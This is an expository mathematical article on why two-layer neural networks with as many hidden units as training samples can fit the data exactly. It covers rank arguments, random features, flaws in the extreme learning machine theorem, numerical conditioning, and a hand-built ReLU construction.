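# Interpolation thresholds in two-layer neural networks: why as many hidden units as training samples give zero training error

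## The network as a system of equations

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a given kind of network, trained in a given way, matches all of those answers exactly. If a network has one layer of hidden units and training changes only the weights that combine those units into an output, it reaches the threshold when it has as many hidden units as there are examples. Each example contributes one equation and each hidden unit one unknown, and n equations in n unknowns normally have exactly one solution.

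Interest in the threshold grew after Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that error on new data often peaks near the threshold and falls again beyond it. They named this pattern double descent.

### The hidden output matrix

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = a₁ g(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ g(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N g(w_N·x + b_N).

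Each of the N terms contains one hidden unit, and N is called the width of the network. Unit i multiplies the input by its weights wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear activation function g. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weights aᵢ then combine the units' outputs into a single number.

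The training set consists of n samples, each an input xⱼ with a target yⱼ. Suppose that someone chooses the hidden weights and biases, perhaps at random, and never changes them. The output of unit i on sample j is then a known number, and all of these numbers fit in a table with n rows and N columns. This table is the hidden output matrix Φ. Asking the network to reproduce every target means asking for output weights that satisfy

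Φa = y,

where a is the list of output weights and y the list of targets. The network is still a non-linear function of x, but it is linear in a, and only a is unknown. *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random* (2020) uses the same equation, in the form f = Xv, to study networks with random hidden weights. Training a network this way also goes under the name of extreme learning machine, which *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes as fixing the inner weights and computing either an exact fit or a least-squares one from the remaining coefficients.

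### Fewer units than samples

Two samples are enough to show every case. Let the input be a single number, with target 1 at x = 1 and target 3 at x = 2. Start with one hidden unit, max(x, 0), whose outputs on the two samples are 1 and 2. The equations are

a₁ = 1 and 2a₁ = 3,

and no number satisfies both. The system is over-determined: it has more equations than unknowns. The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the weight that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Here that weight is a₁ = 1.4. The network returns 1.4 and 2.8 in place of 1 and 3, and the squared errors, 0.16 and 0.04, add up to 0.20. This leftover is the residual.

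If the targets had been 1 and 2, the single unit would have fitted them exactly. An over-determined system can therefore have a solution, but only for special targets. As a₁ varies, the pair of outputs moves along a line in the plane, and a pair of targets chosen independently of that line will almost surely not lie on it. In general, the possible outputs of N fixed units on n samples form a subspace of at most N dimensions in n-dimensional space, and least squares finds the point in that subspace nearest to y.

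An apparently stronger theorem in the literature on extreme learning machines states that, for any positive tolerance, some number of random units N ≤ n brings the error below that tolerance. *A VEST of the Pseudoinverse Learning Algorithm* (2018) objects that the proof covers only N = n, where an invertible Φ already makes the error exactly zero, and that no result in linear algebra guarantees an arbitrarily small residual for most data sets when N < n. *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine* (2024) agrees that a random choice of hidden weights does not guarantee that the equations have a solution or that the residual falls below a given tolerance. The line in the plane illustrates the problem, since no choice of output weight changes the line's distance from the targets.

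### As many units as samples

Now add a second unit, max(x − 1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1 on the two samples. The equations become

a₁ = 1 and 2a₁ + a₂ = 3,

with the single solution a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1. The residual is zero, so the network interpolates. Other targets would have given other weights, but always exactly one pair of them.

This depends on the second unit's outputs not being a multiple of the first unit's. If the second unit had been max(2x, 0), its outputs would have been 2 and 4, twice those of the first, and the equations a₁ + 2a₂ = 1 and 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 3 would have contradicted each other. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns one can pick so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and counting rows in the same way gives the same number. The matrix with the doubled unit has two columns but rank 1, because the second column is twice the first.

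If the n × n matrix Φ has rank n, it has an inverse Φ⁻¹, which undoes multiplication by Φ, and a = Φ⁻¹y solves the system for every list of targets y. With lower rank, Φ has no inverse, and the system has no solution for most targets. Two identical inputs lower the rank because they produce identical rows, and no function can return two different targets for the same input. The result that as many hidden units as samples give zero training error therefore requires distinct samples. The next section proves that with distinct samples and a suitable activation function, a random hidden layer gives Φ full rank.

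Many networks also add a constant to the output. This adds one unknown and a column of ones to Φ, so n − 1 hidden units can fit n samples. The interpolation theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) takes this form. The two-layer network defined above has no such constant, so the count remains n hidden units.

### More units than samples

With a third unit, max(2x − 3, 0), whose outputs on the samples are also 0 and 1, the equations are

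a₁ = 1 and 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 3.

These equations require only that a₁ = 1 and a₂ + a₃ = 1. The system is under-determined, and infinitely many choices of weights fit the data exactly. These solutions form a line, which has dimension one. In general, when Φ has rank n, the set of solutions has dimension N − n, because each independent equation removes one degree of freedom.

The same count applies to any model that is linear in its unknowns. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, fits polynomials to 51 samples of a smooth curve, with powers of x in place of hidden units. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, and exactly one choice of them fits all the samples. At degree 60 there are 61 coefficients, and the exact fits form a 10-dimensional family.

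All solutions in such a family give the same outputs on the training samples, but their outputs can differ greatly elsewhere. At x = 1.5, halfway between the example's two samples, the weights (1, 1, 0) give an output of 2, while the weights (1, 10, −9) give 6.5. The equations therefore don't determine what the network predicts away from the training samples, and a further rule is needed to select one of the solutions.

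The most common rule is to take the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose output weights have the smallest sum of squares. In the example it is (1, ½, ½), with a sum of 1.5, against 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 182 for (1, 10, −9). There is always exactly one such solution. *Gradient-Free Learning Based on the Kernel and the Range Space* (2018) gives explicit formulas for both kinds of system, in which Φᵀ stands for Φ with its rows and columns exchanged:

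- a = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy, the least-squares solution, when the columns of Φ are independent;
- a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm solution, when the rows are independent.

The least-squares and minimum-norm solutions both come from applying the pseudoinverse of Φ to y, and both reduce to Φ⁻¹y when Φ is square and invertible. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that finding the least-squares fit when there are too few unknowns is a different task from selecting one exact fit when there are too many.

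Choosing the minimum-norm solution is less arbitrary than it looks, because gradient descent, a standard training method, can lead to the same solution. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Petersen and Zech show that, for a linear system and small enough steps, gradient descent started from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution. From another starting point it ends elsewhere, because any part of the initial weights that has no effect on the training samples stays unchanged. In the three-unit example, a start at (0, 3, −3) leads to (1, 3.5, −2.5). *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random* makes the same point about random initial weights, and notes that a decay term, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, restores the minimum-norm solution.

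### Training error, test error and noise

The training error is the average error on the samples used for fitting. With squared errors, the one-unit network above has a training error of 0.10, half of 0.20, and the networks with two and three units have zero training error. The test error is the expected error on new samples from the same source. Practitioners estimate it on data not used for fitting.

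Suppose the true relation in the example is y = 2x − 1, so the value at x = 1.5 is 2. The weights (1, 1, 0) predict it exactly, the minimum-norm weights predict 1.75, and the weights (1, 10, −9) miss by 4.5, all with zero training error. The minimum-norm solution avoids the large error but is not the most accurate of the three. *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random* suggests that in wide random networks the minimum-norm solution would have the smallest error on new data. That may be a fair expectation for such networks, but this three-unit example shows that it does not hold in general.

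Real targets usually contain noise, such as measurement errors, wrong labels, or influences missing from the inputs. A network that interpolates reproduces this noise. If the target at x = 2 were 3.5 because of a measurement error of 0.5, the two-unit network would return 3.5 there, while the one-unit network's fitted value would rise by 0.4, from 2.8 to 3.2. With more samples per unit, least squares averages out more of the noise.

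The traditional advice on model size rests on a decomposition of prediction error. Zhao splits the expected squared error on a new sample into three parts: the noise in that sample, which no model can remove; the squared bias, a systematic error that comes from a model too limited or constrained to represent the truth; and the variance, which measures how much the fitted function changes from one training set to another. Adding parameters was supposed to lower the bias and raise the variance, with the best model somewhere in between. Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook that says a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". This view is still taught. In *Generalization* (Gardos, 2026), a set of slides for a Boston University course, the training error of fitted polynomials falls to zero as their degree rises, while the test error is lowest for a cubic.

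The advice is sound for the cases it came from, but it offers little guidance when many exact fits exist and a rule selects among them. Petersen and Zech fit 18 noise-free samples of a smooth curve with a growing number of randomly drawn functions. With 18 functions, the only exact fit oscillates strongly between the samples. With 40, there is a 22-dimensional family of exact fits, and the minimum-norm fit looks closer to the true curve than any of the fits they display with fewer functions, including one with 15 functions that does not interpolate the samples.

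### Counting units and counting parameters

So far only the output weights have been unknown. In most practical networks, training changes the hidden weights and biases too. Each hidden unit has d input weights, one bias and one output weight, so a network with a single output has P = N(d + 2) trainable parameters. P now replaces N in the comparison with the sample count.

With fixed hidden weights, the network needed two units to fit the two samples in the example. If training can also adjust the hidden weights, one unit is enough, because max(2x − 1, 0) with output weight 1 returns 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2.

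The equations are no longer linear, however, and having enough parameters does not guarantee a solution. A single ReLU unit on one input has three trainable parameters, but it cannot fit two samples with targets 1 and −1, because its output never changes sign. Belkin and colleagues therefore state the rule as an expectation that a network with one output needs at least as many parameters as data points to interpolate.

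A network that sorts images into K classes usually has one output per class, so each sample supplies K equations, for a total of nK. If the hidden layer is fixed, each output has its own N weights and its own system with the same Φ, so the number of unknowns is also multiplied by K and the threshold stays at N = n. If all weights are trained, the outputs share the hidden weights, so P = N(d + 1 + K) grows more slowly with K than the number of equations. The counts for 1,000 samples with d = 8 are as follows.

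| Trainable weights | Outputs | Equations | Unknowns | Width at which unknowns first match equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 1 | 1,000 | N | 1,000 |
| Output weights only | 5 | 5,000 | 5N | 1,000 |
| All weights | 1 | 1,000 | 10N | 100 |
| All weights | 5 | 5,000 | 14N | 358 |

Overlooking the factor K can make a network seem to be above the threshold when it is below it. Petersen and Zech compare well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and find that all of them have more parameters than training images, the largest by a factor of about a thousand. But ImageNet has roughly a thousand classes, so each image contributes about a thousand equations. By the estimate of Belkin and colleagues, exact interpolation may therefore take around a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks have. A classifier with ten parameters per image has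 only about one parameter for every hundred equations. It may still label every training image correctly, since that only requires the right class to have the largest output, not all thousand outputs to match their targets exactly.

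## A random hidden layer with one unit per sample

With n hidden units and n samples, Φ is a square matrix, and the network can fit every list of targets exactly if and only if Φ is invertible. Φ is invertible for almost every choice of hidden weights and biases if the inputs are distinct and the activation function g is analytic but not a polynomial. A function is analytic if its Taylor series around each point converges to the function near that point. The exponential, sine, tanh and logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) are analytic. ReLU is not analytic, because it has a corner at zero.

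"Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights. Weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution, fall outside this set with probability one. Hidden units whose weights are drawn at random and not trained are called random features.

### Three samples and three units

Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the targets are 1, 0 and 1, and the three hidden units compute exp(wx) without biases. If the weights are chosen so that exp(w) is 1, 2 and 3, each unit's outputs are successive powers of its exp(w).

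| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The determinant of a square matrix is zero exactly when the matrix has no inverse. Here it is 2, so the equations have a single solution, with output weights 3.5, −4 and 1.5. At x = 1, for example, the network returns 3.5 − 8 + 4.5 = 0.

If exp(w) takes the values r₁, r₂ and r₃ instead of 1, 2 and 3, the determinant is (r₂ − r₁)(r₃ − r₁)(r₃ − r₂), which is zero only if two units have the same weight. In the three-dimensional space of weights, the points with two equal weights form three planes. A plane has no volume, so a random draw misses all three with probability one.

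If g(t) = t replaces the exponential and each unit has a bias, a unit with weight w and bias b returns b, w + b and 2w + b on the three samples. The middle output is the average of the outer two, and any weighted sum of such units has the same property. The rank of Φ is therefore at most 2, however many units the network has. The targets 1, 0, 1 do not have this property, so the network cannot fit them exactly. The least-squares fit returns 2/3 at every input, with a total squared error of 2/3.

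### Why the matrix is almost always invertible

The closest published version of the proof is by Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*. It starts by choosing a direction w and reducing each input xⱼ, a list of d numbers, to the single number sⱼ = w·xⱼ. Two inputs xⱼ and xₖ get the same number only if w is perpendicular to their difference. For each pair of distinct inputs, these directions form a hyperplane, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the whole space, so some w makes all the sⱼ different.

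Next, consider only units whose weights are a multiple tw of this direction and whose bias is a common number b. Each value of t gives one possible column of Φ, with entries g(ts₁ + b), …, g(tsₙ + b). Suppose that no n of these columns were independent. They would then all lie in a subspace of dimension less than n, and some list of numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, would be perpendicular to every one of them:

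c₁ g(ts₁ + b) + … + cₙ g(tsₙ + b) = 0 for every t.

The Taylor series of g around b turns each term into a power series in t:

g(tsⱼ + b) = g(b) + g′(b) sⱼ t + ½ g″(b) sⱼ² t² + …

A power series that equals zero for all small t has only zero coefficients. The coefficient of tᵏ in the sum is the k-th derivative of g at b, divided by k!, times

c₁ s₁ᵏ + … + cₙ sₙᵏ.

If the derivative is not zero, this weighted power sum must be.

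A suitable b is a point where g and its first n − 1 derivatives are all non-zero. Such a point exists because g is not a polynomial, so none of its derivatives is zero everywhere. Each derivative is also analytic, so its zeros are isolated, and almost every b avoids them all. For sine, b = 1 works, but b = 0 does not, because sine and its even-order derivatives are zero there.

The power sums for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1 must now all vanish. They amount to n linear equations for c₁, …, cₙ, and their coefficients are the powers of the sⱼ. This is a Vandermonde matrix, whose determinant is the product of all the differences sₖ − sⱼ with j < k. The sⱼ are distinct, so the determinant is not zero and the only solution is c₁ = … = cₙ = 0. That contradicts the assumption. Some n values of t therefore give independent columns, and some choice of hidden weights makes Φ invertible. (In the exponential example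 Φ itself is a Vandermonde matrix, which is why its determinant is a product of differences.)

If Φ is invertible for one choice of hidden weights and biases, it is invertible for almost all choices. Its determinant is a sum of products of its entries, and each entry is an analytic function of the hidden weights and biases, so the determinant is analytic in all n(d + 1) of them. The determinant is nonzero for at least one choice, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves this property of analytic functions in a few lines of calculus. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) and *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) use the same step for networks with many layers.

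For a hidden layer of N units, the rank is the smaller of N and n for almost all weights. If N is greater than n, any n of the units already give rank n. If N is less than n, the N columns are independent because adding more units can extend them to an invertible n × n matrix. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, obtain the same rank for generic data and weights taken together. The argument above is slightly stronger on this point because it covers every set of distinct inputs.

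The proof uses derivatives only up to order n − 1, so it also holds when g is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or more. Polynomials of low degree fail because they have too few coefficients. If g has degree m, the network can compute only polynomials of degree at most m in d variables. Such a polynomial has (m + d)!/(m! d!) coefficients, and the rank cannot exceed this number. With a quadratic g and ten inputs, the limit is 66, so no network, however wide, can fit arbitrary targets on 67 samples. Constantinescu and Popescu state a similar limit, but their count omits the constant term and is one too low. For g(t) = t and a single input, their count is 1, although a straight line can fit two samples.

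### The early bounds

The rank argument is older than the extreme learning machine. Sartori and Antsaklis (1991), in *A Simple Method to Derive Bounds on the Size*, showed that n − 1 hidden units can fit n samples. Earlier proofs had built the hidden layer from hyperplanes that separate the samples from one another. Sartori and Antsaklis observed that these constructions worked because they gave the hidden layer's output full rank, and that one could aim for full rank directly.

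An output bias adds a column of ones to the matrix of unit outputs, so n − 1 units are enough to fit n samples. The proof above adapts easily. The possible unit columns span the whole n-dimensional space, so the column of ones and some n − 1 unit columns form a basis. Some weights therefore make the combined matrix invertible, and by analyticity almost all do. In the exponential example, the first unit returns 1 on every sample and acts as an output bias of 3.5, so two ordinary units are fitting three samples.

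Sartori and Antsaklis tried the method on 28 patterns, made by placing seven letters in four positions on a 4 × 4 grid. They drew the weights of 27 tanh units uniformly between −1 and 1. The matrix had rank 28, and solving the linear equations reproduced every target. The method also worked with 63 units on 64 points in a square and with seven units on eight samples of a sine wave.

Their paper says that the hidden weights can be chosen "almost arbitrarily", arguing informally that the determinants that would have to vanish for a choice to fail do so only for special weights. But for g(t) = t and three or more samples on a line, they vanish for all weights. The claim also fails for the sign function, the one activation for which their paper proves that suitable weights exist. With two samples and one unit, sign(wx + b) takes different values on the two inputs only if it switches between them.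 Otherwise, its column is a multiple of the column of ones and the determinant is zero, which happens for a whole region of weights. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (2017) later gave a rigorous construction with n − 1 units and the column of ones.

Huang and Babri (1998) showed that, with almost any non-linear activation function, a network needs at most n hidden units to fit n samples if the hidden weights are chosen to suit the data. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, claimed that random hidden weights are enough, and based the extreme learning machine on this claim. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, pointed out that Broomhead and Lowe, and Pao and colleagues, had already proposed the essence of the method.

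### The flaw in the 2006 theorem

The theorem of Huang and colleagues is false as stated. They state that for n distinct samples and n hidden units, Φ is invertible with probability one if the hidden weights and biases are drawn from any continuous distribution and the activation function g is infinitely differentiable. But g(t) = t is infinitely differentiable and never gives an invertible Φ for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. A constant g, one of the counterexamples in *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine*, fails for any two samples.

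Its proof contains a mistaken step. Huang and colleagues fix a unit's weights w and vary its bias b over an interval. They want to show that the resulting columns, with entries g(b + w·xⱼ), do not all lie in a subspace of dimension n − 1. If they did, one of the functions g(b + w·xⱼ) would be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, for every b in the interval. Differentiating this equation repeatedly gives infinitely many equations for only n − 1 unknown coefficients, which the paper calls "contradictory".

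The equations need not contradict one another. The exponential is its own derivative, so every differentiation produces the same equation. With inputs 0 and 1 and exp(w) = 2, the column for bias b is eᵇ times (1, 2). Changing b only rescales this column, so all the columns lie on one line. For the sine, the columns lie in a plane because sin(b + s) = sin b cos s + cos b sin s. Huang and colleagues include both functions in their theorem, and its conclusion holds for both, but only because a random draw varies w as well as b.

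*A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine* finds the same error and illustrates it with cos 2x = cos² x − sin² x, which still holds with the same two coefficients after any number of differentiations. Some of the paper's other objections are weaker. It points out that infinitely many weight vectors give two samples the same value of w·x, and that two units might receive identical weights and biases. Both are possible but have probability zero, and the 2006 theorem only guarantees success with probability one.

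The theorem would still fail if it excluded polynomials. Let g(t) be e^(−1/t) for positive t and zero otherwise, which is infinitely differentiable, even at zero, but not analytic. *A Fully Dual Domain Decomposition Method for Extreme Learning Machines* (2026) uses this function to refute a related claim about networks that solve differential equations. If w·x + b is negative or zero for every unit on some sample, that sample's row in Φ contains only zeros. When the weights and biases come from a distribution symmetric about zero, each unit has a one-in-two chance of this, so the probability for a given sample is 1/2ⁿ. That is one in eight for three units and less than one in a million for twenty, but never zero. The determinant can therefore be zero on a whole region of weights without being zero everywhere, which is impossible for an analytic function.

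*A Critical Analysis* gives a corrected theorem with a weaker condition on g, essentially that its derivative is continuous and is zero at only countably many points. But the theorem requires linearly independent inputs, so the input dimension must be at least n. A data set of 1,000 samples would need at least 1,000 input variables. The analytic version is much more useful for the usual smooth activation functions because it only needs distinct inputs. *Integer-Only Operations on Extreme Learning Machine Test Time Classification* (2026) still repeats the original statement for any infinitely differentiable function and includes ReLU, although ReLU has no derivative at zero.

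### Why fewer fixed units are not enough

Remove the third unit from the exponential example. The remaining columns are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4), and every combination of them satisfies

2f(0) − 3f(1) + f(2) = 0.

For the targets 1, 0, 1, the left side is 3, so no output weights can fit them. The least-squares residual is 9/14, or about 0.64. Different hidden weights would tilt the plane of possible outputs, but two columns cannot span three dimensions.

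If g is analytic and not a polynomial, fewer than n random hidden units have probability zero of fitting any given list of targets y that are not all zero. Like the column of ones earlier, y can be extended to a basis whose other n − 1 members are unit columns. The determinant of the matrix made of y and n − 1 unit columns is therefore not zero everywhere, and by analyticity it is non-zero for almost all hidden weights. When it is non-zero, y is not a combination of the unit columns. So n − 1 random units fail to fit y with probability one, while n random units fit it with probability one, and the interpolation threshold is exactly n for every such list of targets. A smaller network can interpolate them only if its hidden weights depend on the targets, which is possible when all the weights are trained.

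### Repeated inputs and silent units

When two samples share an input but have different targets, no network can fit both, and the best it can do is return the average of the two targets. Huang and colleagues state their theorem for distinct pairs of input and target rather than distinct inputs, so, read literally, it includes this impossible case. Repeated inputs with equal targets add no new equations, so the number of units needed is the number of distinct inputs.

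Random ReLU units can make a square Φ singular even when all the inputs are distinct. If a unit returns zero on every sample, its column of Φ is all zeros and Φ is singular. This is common in low dimensions. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with w and b drawn from a standard normal distribution, a ReLU unit returns zero on all three samples with probability 0.32. In only 31% of draws do all three units avoid this, so three random ReLU units can fit arbitrary targets at most 31% of the time. If every unit returns zero on the same sample, Φ has a row of zeros and is also singular, as *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes for activation functions of this type. Wang, Cao and Yuan (2014), in *A Study on Effectiveness of Extreme Learning Machine*, had already found that random weights sometimes leave Φ without full column rank, and proposed selecting the weights more carefully.

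A random layer can also fail because its units bend in the wrong places. With a one-dimensional input, a ReLU unit bends at one point, x = −b/w, and is straight everywhere else. If no unit bends between the first and last of three neighbouring samples, the network is a straight line across all three and can only fit targets that lie on a line. The bends must therefore be spread across the data. This probably explains why, in *A Critical Analysis*, 400 random ReLU units failed to fit 400 samples of a rapidly oscillating one-dimensional function, while 8,000 succeeded.

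For ReLU, then, n random units may be enough but are not guaranteed to be. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) shows that n − 1 units and an output bias give an invertible matrix on an open region of weights, so a random draw can succeed with positive probability. Constantinescu and Popescu prove that extra units make success nearly certain. Their theorem covers continuous activation functions, including ReLU, with normally distributed weights, and guarantees rank n with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁰⁰ once the width exceeds a multiple of n log n. The multiple depends on the activation function and the data, and it can be large when some inputs are close together. A ReLU network constructed by hand, described in a later section, needs only one unit per sample.

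### Invertible in theory, singular on a computer

*A Critical Analysis* also trained 400 random sigmoid units on the same 400 samples, and the outputs were far from the targets. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the 2006 theorem, but Φ is invertible with probability one because the inputs are distinct and the sigmoid is analytic and not a polynomial. The errors probably come from rounding, since computer arithmetic usually carries about 16 significant digits.

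This can happen in the exponential example if exp(w) is 1, 1.01 and 1.02 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The determinant falls from 2 to 0.000002, and the output weights that fit the targets 1, 0, 1 become 10,151, −20,200 and 10,050. Large positive and negative terms now have to cancel almost perfectly. Rounding the first weight to 10,150, a change of about one part in ten thousand, lowers all three outputs by 1.

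Singular values measure this sensitivity. When the squares of the output weights a sum to one, the length of Φa can be anything from the smallest to the largest singular value of Φ. The smallest is zero exactly when a square Φ has no inverse. Nguyen and Khong (2026) explain in *Spectral Stability of Pseudoinverse-Based Extreme Learning Machine* that an error in the targets can cause an error in the output weights as large as the target error divided by the smallest singular value. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number. Once it approaches 10¹⁶, rounding errors are as large as the smallest singular value, and Φ is numerically indistinguishable from a singular matrix. Nguyen and Khong also compared ways of computing the pseudoinverse. On severely ill-conditioned test matrices, all 36 runs of the iterative methods failed, while some runs of methods that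 compute the singular values directly succeeded.

Smooth units on a low-dimensional input are especially prone to this. *Spectral convergence of random feature method in one dimension* (2025) proves that the singular values for tanh units fall exponentially fast when the weights are not too large relative to the input interval. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so it behaves the same way. A few simple functions, such as low-degree polynomials, can approximate all of these units with tiny errors. The network is therefore almost like one with a polynomial activation function, where extra units cannot raise the rank. This fits the sigmoid experiment, where the outputs were nearly the same with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 units.

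*Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (2026) extends the analysis to inputs with several variables and finds that smoother activation functions make the singular values fall faster. It also cites experiments in which the problem eases as the input dimension grows. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) distinguishes exact full rank from numerically stable full rank. Analytic units give Φ exact full rank with probability one, but their smoothness can also make Φ nearly singular, so its full rank may not be numerically stable.

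A square Φ is badly conditioned even with less troublesome units. In *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, Chen and Schaeffer (2021) studied random waves, units of the form exp(i w·x), on normally distributed inputs. At N = n, the smallest squared singular value divided by N is on average at most 1/N plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows, while the largest is on average at least 2 − 1/N. With many input variables, the matrix therefore gets closer to singular as N and n grow together. If N exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, or n exceeds N by one, and the input dimension is high enough, all the scaled values are close to 1 and the matrix is well conditioned. In an experiment with 100 samples of three variables, Chen and Schaeffer varied the width up to 500, and the condition number peaked at 100 units for both random waves and ReLU. The test error peaked at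 the same width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise attributes the peak of double descent in random-feature models to the large condition number of a nearly square Φ.

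## A ReLU network built by hand with one unit per sample

Random ReLU units can fail to fit the data because they bend in the wrong places or return zero on every sample. Choosing the bends to suit the inputs avoids both problems. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of n ReLU units that fits any targets on n distinct samples. Its output weights can be found one at a time by substitution.

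### One threshold below each sample

All the hidden units share one direction v, a list of d numbers, so their outputs depend on an input x only through the single number s = v·x. As in the proof for random units, almost every direction gives the n samples n different values of s. Sort the samples by these values and choose thresholds t₁, …, tₙ between them:

t₁ < s₁ < t₂ < s₂ < … < tₙ < sₙ.

Unit i computes max(s − tᵢ, 0), so on sample j the first j units are positive and the rest are zero. Φ is therefore lower triangular, and its diagonal entries sᵢ − tᵢ are all positive. Its determinant is the product of these entries, which is nonzero, so Φ is invertible.

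Take the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the thresholds 0, 1.5 and 3, and the targets 3, −1 and 2.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

The first row gives a₁ = 3. The second then becomes 6 + 0.5a₂ = −1, so a₂ = −14. The third becomes 12 − 35 + a₃ = 2, so a₃ = 25.

The network has 2n + d weights: d for the direction, n for the thresholds and n for the outputs. Only the output weights depend on the targets, so there are still n unknowns for n equations. An ordinary two-layer network stores a separate copy of the direction for every unit, so *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) counts (d + 2)n weights. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, sharing the direction reduces the total from 117.7 million weights to 102,352.

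Zhang and colleagues also write that two-layer networks can fit any sample once they have more parameters than data points. Their theorem doesn't prove this, and a single ReLU unit is a counterexample because it has three parameters but cannot fit two data points with targets 1 and −1.

For some data sets, n units is close to the minimum even if training can adjust every weight. The output of a network with N ReLU units has at most N bends along a line, so it has at most N + 1 straight pieces. If n samples lie on a line and their targets alternate between high and low, the slope must change sign from each gap to the next, which takes at least n − 1 pieces. So N must be at least n − 2, which is the bound Yun and colleagues prove.

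### Predictions between the samples

At input 3, the example network outputs 9 − 21 = −12, although the targets on either side are −1 and 2. Its output rises to 4.5 at the second threshold, falls with slope −11 until the third, and then rises with slope 14.

Other thresholds fit the same three samples equally well. If the second threshold moves from 1.5 to 1.9, the prediction at 3 falls to −68. If the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, the last two of which coincide with samples, Φ is still triangular and the output weights are 3, −7 and 5.5. The network then joins neighbouring samples with straight lines and predicts 0.5 at 3.

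With one more unit, the network can fit the samples and still predict any number at input 3. Petersen and Zech observe that if a network can fit one more sample than the training set contains, any unseen input can serve as the extra sample. With thresholds 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the output weights 3, −14, 224 and −622 fit the three samples and give 100 at input 3. An exact fit by itself therefore does not constrain predictions between samples.

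Limiting the function's steepness does narrow the possibilities. The targets fall by 4 between inputs 1 and 2, so every exact fit must somewhere have a slope of at least 4 in size. If the true function is never steeper than that, its value at input 3 is at most 4 above its value at 2 and at most 4 below its value at 4, so it lies between −2 and 3. The midpoint, 0.5, has the smallest worst-case error, and here it agrees with the straight line. Petersen and Zech prove that this midpoint rule is optimal for any number of samples and inputs, and that a ReLU network with more layers can compute it. The later section on handwritten digits examines whether small weights explain good predictions.

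### Close samples and large weights

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 1.01, the thresholds 0 and 1.005, and the targets 3 and −1. The first output weight is again 3, but the second must satisfy

3.03 + 0.005a₂ = −1,

so a₂ = −806. At input 2, the network returns about −796.

Part of this growth is unavoidable. Lowering the second threshold to 1 halves the weight to −403, but every exact fit must fall by 4 over a distance of 0.01, which requires a slope of magnitude at least 400. The slope of a ReLU network is at most the sum of |aᵢ| times the length of wᵢ, so this sum must be at least 400 in any ReLU network that fits these two samples, however the magnitude is split between hidden and output weights. For deeper networks, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives lower bounds on the width and depth needed to fit any set of samples that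 are at least a given distance apart.

Projecting onto one direction makes the problem worse, because two very different images can have almost the same value of v·x. If 50,000 projected values were spread uniformly at random over an interval of length 1, the smallest gap would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on average. If the targets at those two points differed by 1, the network would need a slope of about 2.5 billion between them. The construction proves that an exact fit exists, but it is impractical for a large set of images.

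Badly placed thresholds can produce huge weights even when the samples are well separated. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, all with target 1, the first threshold is at 0, and each later threshold is 1/3 below its sample. After each sample, the output moves away from 1 over a distance of 2/3 and must return to 1 over the remaining 1/3, so each slope is −2 times the previous one. The slopes are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, and at the thirtieth sample the slope exceeds 500 million in magnitude. If each later threshold is at the preceding sample instead, the output weights are 1, −1 and then all zeros.

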